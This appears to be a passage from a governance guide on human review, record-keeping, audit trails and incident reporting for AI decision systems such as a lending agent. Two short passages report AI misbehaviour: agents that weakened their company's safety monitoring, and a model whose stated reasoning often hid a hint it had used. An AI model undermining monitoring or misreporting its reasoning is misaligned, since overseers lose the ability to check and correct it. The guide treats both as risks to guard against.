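### How many reviewers

At 12 minutes each, 500 reviews take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. A reviewer who has six productive hours a day can do 30 cases, so the lender needs 17 reviewers (100 ÷ 6 = 16.7). If it hires fewer and still expects them to finish, each case gets less time.

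| Reviewers | Minutes available per case | Cases finished at 12 minutes each | Left over each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 12.2 | 500 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 300 | 200 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 150 | 350 |

With five reviewers, each case gets 3.6 minutes. That might be enough to open the file and read the payslip, but not to phone the employer. If the reviewers take 12 minutes per case, they leave 350 cases undone each day and are 1,750 behind after a five-day week. A lender that can only afford five reviewers should choose the 150 most useful cases a day and admit that it reviews 1.5% of applications.

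Seventeen reviewers are also too few in practice. If the agent runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the 3,500 weekly cases take 700 hours and need 24 people. If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of working days, the number rises to 28. A fault sends more cases to review when the reviewers are already busiest. Directors should therefore ask for the number of cases per reviewer on the worst day of the quarter as well as the average.

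### What to write down

A recorded reason lets a colleague find other applicants with the same problem. An override record at the lender could look like this.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Case, date and time | Application 48213, Tuesday, 10:42 |
| System and version | Lending agent, version 7.3 |
| What the system decided | Refuse; monthly income €400 |
| Why the case came to review | Income unusually low for the job |
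| Reviewer and role | Loan officer, staff number 112 |
| Time spent and documents opened | 11 minutes; payslip, bank statement |
| Action | Rejected before the letter went out |
| Reason | Misread document: "Payslip covers one week, not one month" |
| Decision made instead | Approved €6,000 on a monthly income of €1,733 |
| Anyone else who had to agree | Nobody |
| Similar cases | 11 since Monday; team leader told |
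| Later result | Repayments up to date after six months |

The software can fill in most of these fields by itself. To keep corrections easy, the officer should only have to pick a reason from a short list and add a sentence. The lender also needs a record of every review in which the officer agreed with the agent, because otherwise nobody can calculate an override rate. When someone limits or stops the system, the record should also show who restarted it and what evidence they had that the fault was gone. (How long to keep all this, and how to stop anyone altering it, is a matter for the audit trail.)

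Nurses can't fill in twelve fields for every false sepsis alarm. One tap on "already treated", "other cause" or "doesn't fit the patient" would be enough, though any case of sepsis the alert missed would need a fuller record. The delivery vehicle can automatically log the operator's commands and how long the operator took to press the button after the warning appeared on the screen.

### The right to a human in European law

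Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the lender's agent, these duties start in December 2027.

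Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the problem. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment that affect it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification. A line in the manual warning against over-reliance would then count as compliance, and the lender could still give its reviewers 3.6 minutes per case. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. They also warn that providers might design systems that encourage people to overrule correct outputs.

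A refused applicant's right to have a person look again comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, not from the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article's wording on contracts, so a lender that relies on the contract exception should check the current text.

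The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank would be unable to explain the score to the applicant. A lender therefore can't assume that having a loan officer sign the letter avoids Article 22, because if the officer almost always follows the score, calculating it is already the automated decision.

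This adds to the hypothetical lender's staffing needs, because reviewing 5% of applications in advance doesn't help applicants in the other 95% who ask for a human review afterwards. If 3% of the 4,000 people it refuses each day asked for one, the lender would need four more reviewers to handle 120 more reviews, or 24 more hours of work, each day.

### American state laws

Several US states now forbid health insurers to leave denials of care to software. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas doesn't allow an automated system to make such a denial even in part, and since July 2026 Arizona has required a medical director to review each one individually. These laws bind insurers, so they don't cover the hospital's sepsis alert. They also mostly can't govern Medicare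 Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but federal rules there also require a suitable health professional to review these denials. The state laws specify who must decide more clearly than how much time the decision should take.

Colorado's rules are broader. The state passed a general AI law in 2024 that never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, states that a company must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision against a consumer. The consumer can correct wrong personal data and request "meaningful human review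 and reconsideration". But a company owes the review only where it is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November. The attorney general also kept the date in the draft rules of 6 October, and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations want stronger rules.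 A lender with customers in Colorado should have its reviewers ready by January.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but, according to DLA Piper (2026), apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender whose staff properly analyse each case and have the authority to change the result could fall outside California's rules but still be covered in Colorado because the software influenced the staff.

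### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, depends on whether humans really made the decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people who leave hospital for a nursing facility. The nH Predict tool compares each patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive and a prominent critic of the industry.

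The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made them instead.

UnitedHealth Group denies this. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict to deny care. Coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

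Potter cites reporting by the news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the reporting is right, both accounts could be partly true. A physician might judge every denial carefully, while the tool's estimate influenced which patients were reviewed and when, and coordinators had a reason to refer anyone who stayed longer than projected.

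The best-known figure in the case is the complaint's allegation that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% appealed, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals don't establish a 90% error rate for the other 9,980 denials. They do show that an appeal process protects few people when hardly anyone uses it.

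On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that would settle whether the nH Predict tool made coverage decisions, a question the judge left open. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings the company expected. It also covers performance reviews, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, including its members' names. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

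That is still undecided. At a hearing on 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the later steps, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The previous timetable, set out in Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members and would have had the case ready for trial in December 2027. In a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used the tool, briefing on the same question runs until April 2027, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

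In November UnitedHealth published a review of its medical policies, the criteria that inform its approvals and denials. The review found minor problems with how the company writes the policies but didn't examine how staff apply them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). A board that wants to know whether its human review is real should ask for the kind of evidence the judge ordered, starting with what reviewers' managers reward and punish.

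### What an override rate can and can't show

Boards often receive only one measure of human oversight, the share of reviewed decisions that people overruled. Suppose four lenders each review 500 decisions a day.

| Lender | Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Correct decisions reversed | Override rate | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| B | 60 | 8 | 2 | 2% | 54 |
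| C | 150 | 140 | 10 | 30% | 20 |
| D | 20 | 15 | 135 | 30% | 140 |

A and B report the same low override rate, but A has a good agent and careful reviewers, while B's reviewers miss most of the errors. C's reviewers are correcting a bad agent's errors. D's are making a good agent's decisions worse, perhaps because they distrust it or follow an outdated lending policy. A very high rate can also mean that the triggers pick out doubtful cases well.

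An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that this might reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether the officers were using their own judgement.

To tell A from B, the company has to find out how many decisions were wrong. A second officer can redo a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the agent's answer or the first officer's. The company can also compare reviewers. Each handles about 600 cases in a 20-day month, and if the software assigns them at random, an officer who overrules 6 and another who overrules 72 can't both be getting it right. Review times can also help show whether officers are reading the cases. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the complaint alleges that the company's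 doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, which would be too fast to read them.

Managers shouldn't set a target for the override rate. If loan officers must overrule 5% of 500 daily decisions, they will find 25 to overrule, whether or not the agent was wrong.

### Blame for the person nearest the button

When an automated system causes harm, investigators often start with the person who could have intervened. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

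In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Federal investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time, and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Uber had given one person the dull job of monitoring a vehicle that rarely needed intervention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

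Blaming the delivery company's operator would be much less justified. If a cyclist appears 12 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, the vehicle reaches the cyclist in 1.4 seconds unless it brakes. The operator is watching ten vehicles and may be looking at another screen, but the log will accurately show that nobody pressed the stop button.

The company can prevent some of this before launch by listing in the approval record the harms that the operator is not expected to prevent. It then has to address those harms through the software, the speed limit and the choice of streets, and the executive who owns the system answers for them. After an accident, investigators should work out whether the operator had the time, information and authority to act before writing "operator error". The EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage, rather than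 why the person missed one. If a loan officer with 3.6 minutes per case overlooks a weekly payslip, the investigation should also cover whoever decided that five reviewers were enough.

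## Keeping records that a regulator can check

Anyone investigating an overlooked payslip has to work from the records the lender kept at the time. An examiner can test those records by picking a past decision and asking the lender to reconstruct it. The lender passes if someone new to the case can reconstruct the decision from the audit trail alone.

### One refused loan

Suppose the lender is American and its agent refuses a woman an $8,000 loan on 10 March 2026. In November, a state examiner picks her application from a list. The lender would need records like these.

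| What the examiner asks for | What the records contain |
| --- | --- |
| Input data and source | Application form; credit file, fetched from the bureau at 14:05; image of a payslip for $612 |
| System version and settings | Agent 7.1, with the text of its instructions; score model 4.2; debt payments capped at 40% of income |
| Output | Monthly income $612; credit score above the minimum; debt payments 69% of income; refuse |
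| Actions taken | Read the form, fetched the credit file, read the payslip, requested the score, refused at 14:07, sent the letter at 14:09 |
| Reviewer and reason | None; the form gave no job title, so the check for unusually low pay didn't run |
| Notice sent | Letter with the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" |
| Approval and validation in force that day | Board approval of 12 January; validation report on version 7.0; note that engineers released 7.1 on 2 March without a retest |

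The income figure, the decision and the letter are consistent, so someone who reads only those will find nothing wrong. The payslip image shows the mistake. The $612 on it is one week's pay, but the agent treated it as a month's when comparing it with the $420 a month she would owe with the new loan. Her monthly income is $2,652 (612 × 52 ÷ 12), so she would owe 16% of it, well within the lender's limit.

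The validators missed the mistake because they never saw version 7.1, as the last row shows. If the register listed only the current status, an examiner in November might see that version 7.4 was validated in September, but couldn't tell that 7.1 had run untested in March. The lender therefore needs a dated history of its approvals, test reports and settings, with the old entries left in place.

Every record also needs the application number, because the credit file, the agent's steps and the letter probably sit in different systems. Those systems' clocks have to agree. If the letter system's clock runs three minutes slow, the letter can appear to have gone out before the agent decided.

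Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a linked record "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. If the lender's agent sends payslips to a second agent that reads documents, the log should record what each agent received and returned. The score model needs its own trail, because a label like "version 4.2" is of little use unless someone can trace it to the data behind it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests giving every training run and data set a unique identifier for this purpose.

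Even a complete technical log can miss failures in work that people and AI share. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and versions won't reveal. If a loan officer had approved this refusal, the examiner would want to know whether the officer opened the payslip or saw only the agent's summary. The override record described earlier has a field for what the officer viewed.

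Once the lender has reconstructed one case, it can look for others like it by pulling every refusal by version 7.1 and rereading the payslips. If it had kept only the income figures, it would have to ask thousands of refused applicants for their payslips again.

When sepsis software misses a case, the hospital has no alert to investigate. To reconstruct what happened, it needs the scores that stayed below the alert threshold and the time each blood result reached the software. Software that scores 300 patients every 15 minutes produces 28,800 scores a day, which take little storage. But the software may save only the alerts, so the hospital has to ask for these other records to be kept.

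### The reasons in the refusal letter

An American lender that refuses an applicant normally has 30 days to send a notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains this requirement of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons must be the principal ones, and *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just point to its internal standards or to a failed credit score. The CFPB's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

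The letter in the example probably satisfies these rules, even though the woman's income was sufficient. The commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the agent did consider an income of $612. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She reads that her income was too low for the loan, and she may believe it. If the letter had included "monthly income: $612", she would have spotted the mistake at once. The rules don't require that line, but it costs almost nothing to print, and it would let 4,000 refused people a day check what the agent read.

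When a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit score, it has to work out which factors mattered most. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 60 | 30 |
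| Card balances | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 145 | 235 | 90 |

Missed payments and a short credit history are the principal reasons. The lender could add card balances as a third, but it shouldn't list time in the job, because that helped the applicant.

This works because the points add up. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input may depend on another. Suppose a model refuses someone who has both a short credit history and a large card balance, but would have approved them if either had been different. One reasonable method might rank the history first and another the balance. The lender should choose a method during validation and store the ranked reasons with each decision, along with the comparison group it used. If it waits until somebody asks, it will have to explain the decision using its current method and model, which may have changed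 since the decision was made.

The CFPB used to spell out what this means for AI. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form unless that reason accurately reflected why they had refused the applicant. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew an earlier circular, on complex algorithms, in May 2025. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK, reports the withdrawal of several items on AI credit denials. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. CustomsMobile's copy of Regulation B still included the sample form in late August 2026, a month after the CFPB's rewrite of the regulation took effect.

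European lenders face a similar demand under data protection law. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that hadn't recorded which data it used would struggle to comply.

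### What the law makes companies keep

Legislators and agencies wrote most of these rules before lenders had AI agents, and the retention periods vary widely.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical and quality-management documents | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
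| Regulation B | US lender | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months after the notice; 12 for most business credit |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies with electronic records that FDA rules require | History of changes to those records | As long as the records themselves |
| California vehicle law | Maker of an autonomous vehicle | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years |

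Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three uses for the logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. The July 2026 amendment delayed these duties without rewriting Articles 12, 18, 19 or 26.

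Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose", and artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial reference site, has the same wording for providers in Article 19. Six months is too short for a lender, because it can take up to a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and by then the lender would have deleted the log of how the agent approved the loan. Banks and other institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents those rules already require, so those rules may also determine how long they keep the logs.

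artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, and doesn't mention when the company stops using it. A hospital alert used for twelve years could therefore outlast its provider's duty to keep the documents.

Under Regulation B, a lender that types items from an application into a computer and decides mechanically from those items alone can keep just those items instead of the whole application, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*. This would be a poor choice for a lender using an agent. For the woman's loan, it would preserve "monthly income $612" and lose the payslip. The rule arguably doesn't cover an agent that reads the payslip itself, because the payslip is what went into the system. The lender should keep the images. It must also keep records beyond 25 months if it knows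 that an agency is investigating it.

FDA's rules on electronic records describe a good audit trail more clearly than the AI Act does. *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trails of every entry that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and states that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The rule is weaker in practice because FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), guidance that is still in place, limits Part 11 to records that other FDA rules require. The guidance also states that FDA doesn't intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements on audit trails and retention, though the other rules still apply.

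Part 11 may therefore cover the complaint files of the company that makes the sepsis alert, but probably not the hospital's log of alerts. American hospitals in Medicare must keep medical records for at least five years. A score that never appeared on anyone's screen may not be part of the medical record, so the hospital should decide for itself how long to keep it.

The delivery vehicle falls outside the AI Act's logging articles. The European Union intends the vehicle rules to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15. These include built-in logging but not the six-month retention period, which is in Article 19. For machinery, it has told the Commission to carry over Article 19 as well. EU vehicle law already requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board, also requires a record of when the system switches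 on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

A collision recorder won't help much when a vehicle blocks an ambulance, because there is no collision to trigger it. The company can't keep all the sensor data either. If each vehicle produces 1 gigabyte a second, 100 vehicles would generate 3,600 terabytes in a ten-hour day. A workable compromise is to overwrite the data continuously but save the last few minutes whenever a vehicle brakes hard or stops in a traffic lane, or an operator steps in.

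### No official format yet

None of these rules specifies what the lender's log should look like. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. For the lender's agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

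In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, published a draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) with clauses on choosing events to log, protecting the log and storing it. According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change. It builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets no fixed schema and offers only a sample data structure, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The international draft does call for details of errors, including failed operations, retries and fallbacks, which would help to catch an agent that treats an empty credit file as a clean one.

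Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. That would leave lenders less than six months before their high-risk duties begin, so they can't sensibly wait for it. A lender that chooses its own fields now should at least use a common file format, because an examiner can do little with 10,000 scanned letters. FDA recommends that companies able to search and sort their records give inspectors copies that can be searched and sorted too, where feasible.

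### How a hash chain exposes changes

An examiner also needs some assurance that nobody changed the records afterwards. A common technique is the hash chain. A hash is a short value that software computes from data. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a small change should produce a different one. Each log entry stores a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

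A reader can check a toy version by hand. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of the sum of its income and seven times the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so its hash is the last three digits of its income.

| Entry | Logged income | Hash | Hash if entry 3 becomes $2,652 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2,613 | 613 | 613 |
| 2 | $1,947 | 238 | 238 |
| 3 | $612 | 278 | 318 |
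| 4 | $3,185 | 131 | 411 |
| 5 | $2,290 | 207 | 167 |

Entry 3 is the woman's application. Suppose an engineer changes the logged income to $2,652, so that the agent appears to have read the payslip correctly. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 3 now gets 318, but the log still has 278. If the engineer replaces that hash too, the calculation for entry 4 gives 411, but its stored hash is 131. Replacing the hash of entry 4 causes a mismatch in entry 5, and so on to the end of the log.

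A three-digit hash is too short for real use. In the toy version, changing $612 to $2,612 would leave the hash at 278, so the change would go undetected. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and no one knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

The chain alone doesn't stop an insider from altering the log. The method isn't secret, so an engineer who can write to the log can change entry 3 and then recompute every later hash. At one entry per application, eight months of decisions come to about 2.4 million entries, which an ordinary laptop could process in under a minute. The altered chain would be consistent and would end in 167.

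To prevent this, the lender can send the latest hash every night to an outsider its staff can't influence, such as an external auditor or a time-stamping service, who stores it with the date. In this example, the outsider holds 207. When the examiner recalculates the chain and gets 167, somebody must have altered an entry made on or before the day the outsider received that hash. Because the outsider holds one hash per day, the examiner can also find the first day that doesn't match.

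An insider can still alter an entry before that night's hash goes out. Sending a hash every hour would reduce the number of exposed entries from as many as 10,000 to about 420. The outsider must refuse any request to replace an old hash, and somebody has to make the comparison from time to time. A mismatch doesn't recover the original entry, so the lender also needs a separate copy of the log.

### What an intact chain can't show

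The log in the example accurately recorded that the agent took the woman's income to be $612, but that figure was already wrong when it was logged. A hash chain would have preserved the error. Checking whether an entry is true requires the payslip image or another source outside the agent.

A chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the software crashes before it writes an entry, or an engineer has configured it to skip some, the next entry links to the last one that exists. Other organisations' records can reveal such gaps. Suppose the credit bureau bills the lender for 70,000 credit files in a week and the log contains 69,640 applications. Some of the 360 extra files may be duplicate requests, but the lender should be able to account for each one. The company that prints the letters can provide a second count.

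An AI system should also have no control over the logs of its own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

### Reruns and stated reasoning

Running a credit score model's decision again is a good check on the records. The same version and inputs should give exactly the same score, and if they don't, one of the records is wrong.

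An agent built on a language model may reach a different decision when it is rerun on the same case. Settings meant to remove randomness don't always do so, partly because a supplier's computers can round numbers differently depending on which other requests they are processing. The supplier may also have retired the version that made the original decision. The CFPB's commentary excuses a lender from keeping paper copies if it can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner". Rerunning a language model isn't a reliable way to do that, so the lender has to store what the model returned at each step.

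Rerunning the agent on the same file can still be informative. If it refuses the woman in 13 of 20 reruns, the original refusal was partly due to chance, and the examiner would want to know how many other applicants were in the same position.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is weak evidence of what caused their actions. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers put hints to the answer in test questions and looked at cases where an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had evidently used them. The model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether it reflects the real causes.

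Validators can test a stated reason by changing the input. If the agent cites low income for a refusal, they can raise the income in a copy of the file and run the agent on it several times. If it keeps refusing, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Because the agent's explanations may be wrong or incomplete, the lender should take the reasons in the refusal letter from the rule or score that produced the refusal. The reasoning text is still worth storing, because a line such as "monthly income $612, from payslip" lets an investigator find an error by checking the payslip.

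### Logs that a supplier holds

The AI Act requires a company to keep logs only if they are under its control. If a supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the lender may control very few of the agent's logs, and an examiner who asks the lender for one will get whatever the supplier chooses to release.

Article 25(4) of the Act, as amended, gives some help to a lender that counts as the provider of its agent. It requires the lender and the suppliers of the agent's models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the lender needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The article doesn't mention logs by name, so the lender should write them into the contract. The lender could ask for the exact model version behind each reply and a record of every tool the agent used, within two working days of a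 request. It should also secure access for at least 25 months after the contract ends, because a supplier has little reason to look after a former customer's logs.

The lender can also keep its own records by passing every request to the language model and every reply through a server it runs, and storing copies of both. Those copies would not include any instructions the supplier adds without showing the lender, or any steps the agent takes inside the supplier's systems. The lender would also have to rely on the supplier to say which model version was used. If those gaps make it impossible to reconstruct a refusal, the lender shouldn't let the agent refuse people on its own.

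### Privacy and deletion

Logs detailed enough for an examiner also contain data worth stealing. After 25 months, the lender would hold about 7.6 million applications, many with payslips attached. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may treat prompts, outputs and logs as data that need managing in their own right, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. Few people need to see a whole file. An engineer investigating slow response times, for example, can work with the time stamps alone.

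The agent shouldn't be able to read old logs when it decides new cases. Regulation B lets a lender keep information in its files that it may not use to evaluate an applicant, such as unrequested details about race in a credit report. If engineers give the agent past cases as examples, or train a new model on them, that information could influence later decisions.

In the EU, applicants can ask the lender to erase their data. The lender can usually refuse during a retention period, because the exceptions to this right include data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. After that, it generally has to delete the data, which is a problem for a hash chain because removing an entry breaks every later link.

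The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain. It encrypts each applicant's file with a separate key and stores the file elsewhere. The log entry contains only a reference number, the technical details and a hash of the encrypted file. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key and the file, and the chain can still be verified. Hashing the unencrypted data would be less safe, because someone could work out the data by hashing guesses and comparing the results. If a hash covers only a monthly income below $10,000, there are only about 10,000 values to try.

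Tests for discrimination have their own retention rules. The amended AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. They must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep all records of a self-test, including its method, results and any corrective action, for 25 months after completing it. The paired applications with different names would probably count as a self-test. A group that lends in both the EU and the United States therefore can't use the same deletion schedule for both.

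## Reporting failures to directors and regulators

In the refused loan example, the lender had the payslip on file for eight months before an examiner's request revealed that the agent had misread it. Complete records didn't help the applicant, because nobody acted on them in time. A company also needs a procedure for reporting failures to people who can act on them, early enough to prevent most of the harm.

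### Six hours or three days

Suppose an update makes the lender's agent count debts that applicants have already repaid, so that it wrongly declines one applicant in ten. At 10,000 applications a day, that is 1,000 people a day, or about 42 an hour. The agent normally declines 40% of applicants, and the fault raises this to 50%. The lender can't tell at first which applicants were wrongly declined, so it has to recheck all the declined applications, which takes 12 minutes each.

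| Agent stopped after | People wrongly declined | Refusals to recheck | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 250 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 |

A team of 17 reviewers, each with six productive hours a day, could recheck the cases in the first row in two and a half days. The cases in the third row would take them 29 working days, and some applicants would lose a flat or a car while they waited. The last row shows the result if directors learn of the fault from a monthly report and nobody stops the agent before then.

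A fault this large is easy to detect. In a normal hour, the agent refuses about 167 of 417 applicants, with a standard deviation of 10. The fault raises that to 208, so software that checks the refusal rate every hour would probably detect it within an hour or two. If the fault affected only one applicant in a hundred, it would add about four refusals an hour, too few to stand out from normal variation. The accumulated excess would take about four days to reach four standard deviations, and by then the agent would have wrongly declined 400 people. Complaints and loan officers' reversals may reveal small faults sooner than any monitor.

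The duty manager shouldn't wait for a director before stopping the agent. Telling the board quickly matters most when managers are reluctant to stop a profitable system, when an attempt to stop it fails, or when the company has to tell a regulator.

### From the first alarm to closure

Suppose the faulty update goes live at 06:00 on a Tuesday. The lender's monitor, which checks the refusal rate every four hours, raises an alarm at 10:00. The lender might set these time limits, all counted from the alarm.

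| Step | What happens | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The monitor alerts the duty manager | – |
| First classification | The duty manager chooses a severity level from what is known | 1 hour |
| Containment | The duty manager stops the agent; engineers save its logs and settings | 2 hours |
| Notice to a named director | The duty manager phones the committee chair and sends a short notice | 4 hours |
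| Fuller report | Risk staff and validators explain the cause and count the people affected | 24 hours |
| Decision | The committee decides on the restart and on what to offer applicants | 3 days |
| Closure | Validators confirm that the fix works and reviewers have finished rechecking | No fixed limit; weekly updates |

The agent stops at 12:00, six hours after the update, so the fault harms about 250 people.

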